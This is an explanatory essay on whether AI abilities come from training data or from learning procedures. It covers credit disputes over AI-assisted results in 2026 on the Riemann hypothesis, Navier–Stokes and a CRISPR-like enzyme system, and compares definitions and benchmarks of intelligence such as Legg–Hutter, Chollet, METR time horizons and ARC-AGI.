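Yue and colleagues count an ability as new if the trained model can solve problems that its base model cannot solve in any realistic number of attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues also look at the method, and count a procedure as new if the base model hardly ever produces it and the trained model can reuse it on other problems. Someone who needs a correct answer on the first try may care only about reliability, and would count a rise in success rate from 0.1% to 90% as a new ability, whatever its source.

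*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates complex abilities by improving the simple steps that make them up. This makes old and new abilities hard to tell apart. If a solution needs several steps in a row, and training raises the chance of getting each step right from 50% to 95%, the chance of getting them all right rises by a much larger factor, so improvement in existing skills can look like a new ability.

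| Steps | Chance per attempt before | Chance in 1,024 attempts before | Chance per attempt after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | almost 100% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 63% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 36% |

By the standard Yue and colleagues use, the model could probably already solve the ten-step problem before training, while solving the twenty-step problem is a new ability. The training did exactly the same thing in both cases, so whether reinforcement learning counts as creating an ability by this standard can depend on how long the test problems are.

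Research on the models' internals has not settled the matter. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changed which answers a model gave but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were close to zero early in training and clearly present at the end. These findings are compatible, because training could create some features and leave others unchanged.

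Even if reinforcement learning only brings out what the base model can already do, those abilities do not necessarily come from the corpus alone, because pretraining is a learning procedure too. A correct solution that a base model finds once in a thousand attempts may not be copied from its data. Ruis and colleagues traced models' answers to pretraining documents, and their results suggest that base models can apply general methods to new numbers. The results of Yue and colleagues are therefore better evidence about which stage of training produces an ability than about whether it came from people or from the procedure.

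## New results of 2026 and the disputes over their origin

The researchers who trained small models on invented biographies and sums knew everything those models had read. Nobody outside the AI companies knows that about the models behind the discoveries of 2026, and some of those discoveries led to arguments about whose ideas they were. These arguments often run together four questions:

- Was the answer in the training data?
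- Were the key ideas there?
- Did people guide the search?
- Did unpublished work reach the model?

For the Page time problem in the physics test, no public text seems to have contained the final number, but a published paper contained most of the method. Unpublished work can also reach a model when a company trains on it, when agents read it while they work, or when somebody who has heard about it writes the prompts. A company's denial of one of these does not cover the others.

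### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. There are 78,498 of them below one million, and the standard formula estimates 78,628. The Riemann hypothesis limits how wrong that formula can be. At one million, it implies an error of less than 550.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem matched the standard statement of the hypothesis exactly, and several independent programs checked the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports further checks with the same result.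 Five days after the release, a group at Anthropic posted a version rewritten with Claude in about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

A proof checker cannot establish where a proof came from, but its result helps determine whether the answer was already in Claude's training data. People have published many supposed proofs of the hypothesis since 1859, and a proof that copied one of their mistakes would have failed the checks. Nobody had produced a correct proof before, so Claude almost certainly did not find one in its training data.

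The training data did contain the conclusion that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Most mathematicians expected this, and Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that they had proved hundreds of results that assume it. Claude and Alpöge therefore had good reason to look for a proof rather than a counterexample.

Some of the key ideas were in the literature too. Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of an argument that Sergei Stepanov used in the late 1960s on a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To show that certain equations do not have too many solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero ten times over, there can be at most 100 solutions.

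Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. According to Alpöge, Claude suggested getting the same effect from a chain of theta lifts, a known way to carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. To study the primes up to X, the chain would need about √X links, or 1,000 for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expects this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

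Stepanov's argument and theta lifts were both available, but using one to replace the missing part of the other appears to be new. Rubinstein's working guide to the proof includes a census of the published results the proof uses. The census will help show how much the proof relies on earlier mathematicians' work, but not who first thought of combining those results, because a theorem can be published fifty years before anyone sees that use for it.

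Some of the ingredients came from AI. Alpöge says it helped him to recognise a weaker form of Stepanov's method in a result from OpenAI. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), AI had also proved a weaker relative of the hypothesis by October, and human experts had worked through that proof. Earlier in the year, Claude had tried and failed to prove the full hypothesis but made progress on a related problem, which Anthropic presented as an example of AI extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'* reports that the mathematician Youness Lamzouri then confirmed that progress by a more intuitive method and went further. By November, people and models had been building on each other's work for months, so the corpus was less purely human than the corpus view usually assumes.

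Alpöge guided the search. He says he had Claude combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and steered it towards the right counterpart of that setting for the real problem. After that, he says, Claude far outpaced him. He is not an expert in some of the mathematics involved, and for those parts he paraphrases Claude's summary. Claude also compiled his timeline of the work.

His account is frank, and he gives away credit he could have tried to keep. But he works for the company that makes Claude, and a complete record of the conversations would be better evidence of who suggested what. Claude's failure earlier in the year does not show how much his guidance mattered, because the model may also have improved in the meantime.

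The proof has not caused a dispute about leaked ideas, because the main unpublished work known to have reached Claude was Alpöge's own thinking, which he supplied on purpose.

AI's 17-million-line argument for the Riemann hypothesis has caused a dispute about whether it counts as a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be something people can understand and share. Lean's check is enough to know that the hypothesis is true, whether or not the argument is called a proof. But their complaint matters for credit, because it is hard to say where the ideas in a proof came from before anyone can say what they are. On 22 November, Rubinstein's guide ran to 265 pages and reduced the central inequality to thirteen simpler claims, none of which it proved outright.

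### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a flow that starts smoothly must always stay smooth or its speed can become infinite in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof, checked in Lean, that the speed can become infinite.

No earlier proof of this is known, so the training data did not contain the answer in any published form, but it did contain the strategy. Both OpenAI and a rival pair, Alpöge and the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. While most specialists were using computer simulations to look for a flow that breaks down, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa built one by hand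 by adding together an infinite series of well-behaved layers.

Their method allows an outside force to push on the fluid, but the prize problem allows this only if the force is smooth. Each layer needed a smooth force, but infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one, just as smooth waves can add up to a wave with sharp corners. By 2023 the two had produced a breakdown with a rough force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The remaining step was to keep the total force smooth, and Quanta Magazine reports that both AI-assisted groups appear to have done this.

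Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Buckmaster said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

#### The 88-hour run

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company's staff heard rumours on 1 September that two of the Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. They had a new model in training that was doing unusually well on mathematics, so they set groups of agents to work on all the open prize problems and some easier ones. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

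The official description of Navier–Stokes lists four statements, and proving any one of them would settle the problem. Two say that flows without an outside force stay smooth. The other two say that a flow can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force. Staff gave the two kinds of statement to separate groups of agents. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours found a breakdown in the Euler equations with no outside force. Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler result. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to other groups.

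A group of roughly 10,000 agents produced the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. They had written some 130 billion tokens on this problem alone. That is about as many words as a hundred people hear in their lifetimes, if each hears a billion, as Sutskever estimates.

People therefore chose the problem, divided up the possibilities, decided which result was promising and carried ideas between groups, but they do not seem to have supplied the mathematics. The organiser of a large research team does much the same, and normally gets some credit for the result but not for the proof. The run is also good evidence for the procedure view, because any mathematician could read the papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, but few had tried to extend them.

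#### What the rumour was worth

A rumour that a problem has been solved tells people that the problem is within reach, even though it contains no mathematics. Suppose a company thinks its model has a 2% chance of solving a famous problem in a week, and the attempt costs $5 million. It would spend an average of $250 million per success. If it hears that somebody else has succeeded with a similar model and raises its estimate to 40%, the average falls to $12.5 million. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, compares this to computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw can now be enough for somebody's agents to find it.

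The rumour was partly wrong. Alpöge and Buckmaster had found a breakdown in the Euler equations with a smooth force, and believed they had found one in an easier version of Navier–Stokes, but they had not solved the prize problem.

Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI learned more than the fact that somebody had succeeded. According to Scientific American, he says the company turned its attention to outside forces, an often ignored part of the prize problem, after hearing about the pair's work. OpenAI denies using their work. The official wording of the problem supports OpenAI, because it mentions a force in both statements about breakdown, and any agent assigned one of them would have met the idea immediately. OpenAI agrees, however, that the whole effort began after the rumour, which supports Buckmaster's account. Nobody has published exactly what OpenAI's staff heard, so we can't tell whether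 the rumour gave them a direction as well as a reason to try.

#### The drafts in Codex

A more serious possibility is that the model had learned from the pair's unpublished mathematics. They had used several AI systems, including OpenAI's, for most of a year, and Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex. When he asked OpenAI whether the model had access to those sessions or had trained on them, OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. He says he asked again about training and got no answer. He also says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the drafts and is not accusing anyone.

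OpenAI later gave a fuller reply. It said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed their user data to solve the problem. It also said it could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

These statements are consistent with each other, because a model can learn from a document in training without anybody at the company opening it. Whether OpenAI could have trained on the drafts depends partly on the type of account. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, explains that by default the company does not train on what business customers enter, while people with personal accounts have to opt out. The public statements don't say which rules covered these sessions. The dates don't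 rule out training on the drafts, since the pair had their Euler result on 15 August, before OpenAI began training the new model on 28 August.

The two sides also disagree about how similar the proofs are. According to Live Science, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches appear to be different, but Buckmaster disputes this. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said its model solved the Euler problem by completely different means, but its Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's.

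That similarity is weak evidence of a leak, because both groups started from the same published papers. A stronger sign would be an unusual step that appears in the private drafts and in OpenAI's proof but in no published work. The obvious place to look for one is the part of the proof that keeps the force smooth. OpenAI could also search its training data for the drafts, ideally with an outside auditor. Finding no drafts there would settle the question. If the search did find them, it would still be unclear how much they helped, because testing that would require training the model again without them and repeating a run that cost millions of dollars.

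The following week, the newsletter article *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) found no evidence that the model had been trained on the drafts. OpenAI acknowledges that Alpöge and Buckmaster were the first to obtain the result for the Euler equations with an outside force.

### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted for editing genes. The same number of hours would take a single agent more than two years of continuous work. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

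Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN reported the objection in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Rodríguez Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had said in September that it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not see them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) in The New York Times.

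Asking whether the answer was in the data means something different here than in mathematics. The DNA sequences were already in the databases, and the discovery was noticing that some of them belonged together and were unlike anything known. The agents read those sequences during the search, so it hardly matters whether Claude had also seen them in training. The general approach was familiar, since biologists had also found earlier CRISPR systems by searching databases.

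Because the databases are shared, two groups can make the same discovery independently, so the overlap with the Copenhagen work is less suspicious than two identical novels would be. Anthropic's denial, if accurate, rules out training on the team's conversations and direct access by its biologists, but somebody in the field could still have passed on a hint.

The two accounts differ mainly over how much guidance the agents received, which an outsider could check. If the agents were instructed to look for new enzymes of any kind, most of the credit for noticing this one belongs to the search. If the instructions named a family of enzymes or a type of bacterium, the person who wrote them had already done part of the work of noticing it.

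### Models that stop at a chosen date

These disputes are hard to settle because the training data are private and include almost everything up to the recent past. A cleaner test would be to train a model only on text from before a certain date and ask it for something people discovered later. Demis Hassabis, a cofounder of DeepMind, has proposed cutting off the data at 1911 and seeing whether the model could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915.

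Several groups have built models of this kind, most of them for other purposes. In late 2025 a group that includes the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth announced Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-weight models whose training data ends at dates from 1913 to 1946. The group wants historians to be able to question a model that has no information about how events turned out. In 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on English text published before 1931.

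Talkie's developers tested whether it could write programs in Python, a language that appeared sixty years after its training data ends, by giving it a few example programs in the prompt. It could solve only simple problems. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. It cannot have copied this from its corpus. It had understood, at least in a practical sense, that subtraction undoes addition, and applied that in a notation it had never seen in training.

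Michael Hla's *Machina Mirabilis* (2026) came closer to what Hassabis had in mind. Hla trained a small model on text from before 1900 and described to it the experiments that led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. Some of its answers pointed in the right direction, such as a statement that light consists of definite quantities of energy. Hla considered the model too small to reason properly.

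#### Leaks

Keeping later knowledge out is difficult. A library may list a book under 1890 although the scan is of a 1960 edition with a modern introduction, and one such introduction could reveal the discovery. An early version of talkie contained knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, even though its training text had been filtered for anachronisms. Later training can also leak knowledge if a modern model writes the practice conversations or scores the answers, because it may introduce or reward ideas that nobody had at the time.

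A leaked answer matters only if the model succeeds, because a failure counts just as much whether or not the model has seen the answer.

#### Small corpora

A model's failure is hard to interpret for a different reason, the scarcity of old text. Each Ranke model learned from about 80 billion tokens and talkie from about 260 billion. The Olmo 3 pretraining corpus is about 74 times as large as Ranke's and 23 times as large as talkie's. Much of the old text also comes from scanned pages, with many letters misread. A model trained on this text may fail to discover relativity simply because it is bad at physics.

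A control can help separate these explanations. Talkie has a twin with the same design, trained on modern web text. Researchers could give such a twin other physics problems of similar difficulty, with answers that appear nowhere in its data. If the twin also fails, the failure of the model trained on old text is weak evidence about whether old text contains enough to make the discovery. If the twin succeeds where that model fails, something in the modern text made the difference.

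#### Hints in the question

The question can also reveal much of the answer. Suppose a physicist in 1900 had to consider 1,000 possible explanations, and a prompt's wording narrows these to four. Choosing among 1,000 takes about ten bits of information and choosing among four takes two, so the prompt has supplied about eight bits. Even a neutral description of an experiment is a hint, because someone who knows the history picked that experiment. Physicists at the time had many puzzling measurements and did not know which ones would overturn their theories.

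People who read a model's answers know the history, and may read a discovery into a vague sentence. Newton had argued that light is made of particles, and nineteenth-century books discussed this at length, so a model could say that light comes in separate pieces by repeating an old idea. Einstein made a more specific proposal in 1905. He proposed that the energy of each piece is proportional to the light's frequency, and predicted how the energy of electrons knocked out of a metal would change with the colour of the light. A model that gave that formula and a correct prediction would have done much more than one that only said light comes in pieces.

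A fair test would mix important experiments with ones that led nowhere, include some invented results as a check, and require numerical answers. Scorers should not know which model wrote each answer, and they should count every attempt, since a model that produces thousands of speculations will sometimes be right by luck.

If a model passed such a test, we would know that the answer was not in its data and that no unpublished modern work had reached it. We would still not know whether the ideas behind the answer came from the data. Einstein built general relativity on a theory of curved space that Riemann had presented in 1854, and the training data of a model with a 1911 cut-off could include that theory too.

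## Definitions of intelligence used in forecasting

If a model trained only on text written before general relativity rediscovered the theory, people would disagree about whether it was more intelligent than a model that had read the theory and could use it equally well, because they mean different things by intelligence. Some of the definitions used in forecasting are based on what a system can do, and others on how well it achieves goals or how efficiently it learns.

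### What a system can do

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues use a higher standard, high-level machine intelligence, which is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Neither definition depends on how the machines acquired their skill.

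Both standards are hard to check. EconoTimes pointed out in October 2026 that OpenAI had reported no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, its own test of work from real occupations. Astra's high scores on puzzles therefore did not show whether it met the company's definition.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a more measurable standard in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. They test ten abilities from a theory of human intelligence, such as reading, mathematics and visual processing, and weight them equally. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both did extremely badly at storing new long-term memories. Because it includes this memory test, the definition takes some account of learning, but only of what a system can learn after its release.

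METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures performance in hours. It times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. A simple curve of the kind METR uses is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *t*/*h*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the horizon. A model with a horizon of eight hours would then complete 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour ones.

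*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

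Most of the tasks involve software, where a program can often check the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do much worse when scored on the overall quality of their work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models in November to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

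### Achieving goals

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that observes its surroundings, acts and receives rewards. Its score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate, and an environment's weight halves with each extra bit of complexity.

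Suppose there are only three environments and two agents, P and Q.

| Complexity in bits | Weight | P's reward | Q's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.8 |

Both agents score 0.25. Q does better in two of the three environments, but P does better in the simplest one, which counts for more than the other two together.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method for finding K. The weights also depend on the programming language, just as the simplest rule for the lamp depended on the language used to describe it. But the formula favors fast learning. An agent that starts with no experience and needs a million attempts to master a maze misses the rewards that a faster learner would have collected by then.

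Legg and Hutter also contributed to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind account of how AI might develop beyond human level. It defines AGI as a system that performs about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence as a system with superhuman abilities at virtually everything people do. As a rough standard, a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in a tenth of the time. These imaginary experts have only the technology of 2010, so they cannot build a superintelligence and ask it for the answer.

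These standards compare results and leave out the resources used in training. Genewein and colleagues use the formula as inspiration for them but do not apply it literally. They also describe AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which has the highest possible score but could not run on any computer. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones a higher starting probability, and updates those probabilities as it acts. They argue that because AIXI is a learning algorithm, it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training algorithm. Comparing it with a trained model requires first giving AIXI the same training data.

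In 2008, Yudkowsky proposed a measure of a system's optimisation power that applies to a single result. It is the negative base-2 logarithm, in bits, of the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the system's own preferences, as the one it achieved.

For example, a delivery driver can visit ten addresses in 3,628,800 different orders. Suppose a program finds a route, and only three others are as short or shorter. Including its own, four routes are at least that good, so its optimisation power is

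−log₂(4 / 3,628,800) = 19.8 bits.

A single best route would score 21.8 bits. A computer that tried 1,000 orders at random and kept the shortest would typically score about ten bits with no cleverness. Yudkowsky therefore defined intelligence as optimisation power relative to the resources a system uses, across many kinds of problem.

### Learning efficiently

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is a product of intelligence and not the same thing. With enough hand-written rules or training examples, developers can make a system very skilled at a task even if it can barely generalise. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it starts with, and what it then experiences, into new skills. Leaving out some of the weights, his formula is the average over many tasks of

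(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience).

Priors are the relevant information a system has before it starts learning, including anything a programmer built in. Experience is the relevant new information it receives as it learns, so repeated or irrelevant text does not count. Generalisation difficulty increases as the test differs more from the practice. Chollet defines these quantities using Kolmogorov complexity, so they cannot be calculated exactly.

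Suppose two chess programs reach the same level of skill and generalise equally far from what they have seen. The first needed 1,000 units of built-in rules and 1,000 units of experience, and the second needed 100 and 900. By Chollet's formula, the second is twice as intelligent, because its rules and experience add up to half as much.

Under this definition, intelligence lies in the learning procedure, and a system that needs more data to learn a skill is less intelligent. AlphaZero's 44 million practice games of chess therefore lower its measured intelligence, even though no human had to play them.

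### Two systems with the same score

Suppose system A trained on 10 billion tokens and system B on 10 trillion, a thousand times as many. Both answer 80% of the questions on a test correctly. They started with the same priors, and the questions were equally unfamiliar to both.

| Definition | Which is more intelligent? |
|---|---|
| Performance | Neither, if they do equally well at the work in question |
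| Legg and Hutter, for the trained models | Neither, if they would also earn equal rewards everywhere else |
| Legg and Hutter, for the learning procedures | Probably A's, because it learns sooner |
| Optimisation power | Neither, if their results are equally good |
| Optimisation power relative to resources | A, if training data counts as a resource |
| Chollet | A, by a factor of up to 1,000 |

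An employer who needs the questions answered has no reason to prefer A, but a hospital that wants to train a system on a rare disease, using data from only a few hundred patients, has a very good reason to choose A's learning procedure.

The judgement in A's favour is based on how the two systems were made, and it might not hold for what they do next. Given the rules of an unfamiliar board game, B may learn it faster because it has read about thousands of other games. B could now be the more efficient learner even though A came from a more efficient learning procedure. Comparisons with people are ambiguous in the same way, because we can compare a trained model with an adult or its whole training with a childhood.

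### Patel's million-fold gap

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay from June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel adopts sample efficiency as one definition of intelligence, meaning how little data a learner needs to become competent in a field. He compares the data used to train models with what a person takes in while growing up. A person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Patel estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which he calls close to a million-fold difference.

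A ratio of a million is near the top of the range these figures give. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens is 50,000 times larger than the person's 200 million, and one of 200 trillion is a million times larger.

Patel also gives examples from physical tasks. People can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that self-driving cars have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times more data, even if all sixteen earlier years of the teenager's life count as practice.

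He argues that better data explains most of the recent progress in AI, and that it is unclear whether training has become much more sample-efficient. Companies pay experts to write examples and scoring guides for very specific tasks, such as converting old documents into polished Word files. Each skill requires at least hundreds of experts, and the industry that supplies them earns billions of dollars a year. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning attempts each problem hundreds or thousands of times.

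Patel treats reinforcement learning as a way of making data, because the model trains on the best of its own solutions. This works only if the model can already find a good solution sometimes. He thinks this is why companies also need so many human examples.

The generated solutions are data in one sense, but the reward and the search that produced them belong to the learning procedure. So his claim that data drives progress depends partly on what he counts as data. Reinforcement learning can also do more than his description suggests. In experiments by Abdulsalam and colleagues, a small transformer learned to solve puzzles that its base model had never solved in 1,024 attempts each.

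Patel also argues from how quickly companies catch up with each other. The research group Epoch estimated that models with downloadable weights were only four months behind the best private ones. Competitors can collect a model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but they cannot copy its training settings or design details that way. If those were the main source of progress, Patel argues, catching up would be harder. But the answers are a product of the leading company's whole procedure, so how easily a skill can be copied from a finished model is weak evidence of what it took to produce that skill the first time.

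Patel thinks current AI can be useful despite the gap. A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would not be worth training, but a company can train a model once and use it in billions of sessions. Companies can also train models for common office tasks. He thinks the gap matters more in jobs that regularly involve unfamiliar problems, including software engineering. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. AI companies hope to automate AI research and use the automated researchers to solve the sample efficiency problem, but he left whether that could work for a later essay.

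### Evolution, the senses and the size of the brain

A common objection is that evolution trained people for hundreds of millions of years before they were born. Patel replies that the human genome is too small to hold a trained network's weights, since it is only about 3 gigabytes and leading models take up terabytes. The genome is even smaller than he says, about 0.75 gigabytes, because it has about 3 billion letters and each is one of only four kinds, which takes two bits to store.

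The genome's size limits how much knowledge people can inherit, but a short inductive bias can still be very useful. Patel himself suggests that evolution found good training settings and objectives for the brain. If so, the gap is good evidence that people have a better learning procedure, as the procedure view would predict.

People also bring a great deal of knowledge to any new task. Video game players, for example, assume that ladders are for climbing and keys open doors. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested the effect of such knowledge with a simple game that people normally finished in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised the objects and other visual cues, people took more than 20 minutes. The experiment shows that comparing an experienced adult with an untrained network is unfair, though it does not separate what players inherited from what they had learned.

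Children also see, hear and touch things. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. At that rate, a child who has been awake for 200 million seconds by the age of 12 would have received 2 × 10¹⁵ bits through one eye. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at about four bits each, contains 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this measure the child would have received more than ten times as much information as a model trained on that corpus, though much of what the eye sends is repetitive.

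Patel puts a person's total input by adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. A corpus of 100 trillion tokens is 10,000 times as large as an input of 10 billion and 1,000 times as large as an input of 100 billion. However, he points out that people who are blind or deaf can be as intelligent as anyone else, so most of this sensory data cannot be essential. The essayist Gwern Branwen makes the same argument in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. Branwen also considers whether children learn quickly because they choose what to explore. In theory that could explain the whole gap in data, but what children actually choose does not seem especially informative.

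The brain's size might help too, since larger networks need less data. By Patel's figures it has about 100 trillion connections, while leading models have roughly 5 trillion weights. He answers with a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted to language models in 2022:

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28.

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. When developers divide a fixed amount of computation between N and D in the best way, the fraction for weights is 0.28/0.34, or 82%, of the fraction for data. An infinitely large network would reduce the fraction for weights to zero. The fraction for data could then be 1.82 times larger without raising the loss, which means that D could fall by a factor of

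1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5.

Patel rounds this to ten, far short of the thousands or millions he wants to explain. The calculation is sound, but it measures learning by how well a model predicts the next token. Language models are already better than people at this, so a person has not matched a model's loss with 200 million tokens. We cannot tell from the formula how much data a much larger network would need to match a person's reasoning.

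Developers have also had little reason to save data while new text was easy to get. Training on the same corpus about four times helps nearly as much as training once on four times as much text. Computation can also replace some experience. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system that Wang and colleagues described in 2024, learns to predict how a game will respond and uses those predictions to plan. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human benchmark on 15 of them. It did very badly on some of the others, especially those that need long exploration before any reward. These methods are good evidence that the gap can shrink, but nobody has shown that they work for everything a language model learns.

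### Learning without retraining

After training, a model can learn from its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, used it to write simple Python programs after seeing a few examples. A current model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading the tool's instructions once. The million-fold gap no longer applies when we compare an adult with a trained model, because both are adding to what they already know.

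Patel anticipates part of this reply. An educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language, but he thinks even pretrained models need something like that for each new skill. His evidence is how much companies spend on experts. That spending shows that more examples make models reliable enough to sell, but not how few would be enough for basic competence. Still, companies would have a strong incentive to stop paying experts if a page of instructions worked equally well.

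In-context learning disappears when the conversation ends, unless the system keeps a record. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that keep such a record while playing unfamiliar video games. They test guesses about a game's rules with short sequences of moves, then save the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and any reusable programs in files. The system does not train any weights on the test games, and it scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, a test that grew out of Chollet's definition of intelligence.

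### Where the ARC-AGI tests stand

Chollet introduced the first ARC test in his 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle but need only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Chollet hoped this would make prior knowledge roughly equal for everyone, so that scores would reflect how well people and machines learn from a few examples.

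ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in the 2026 competition passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The best score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions. A player has to discover the controls, rules and goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By December, several newer models had high scores in at least one of two setups.

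| Model | Standard setup | Company's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

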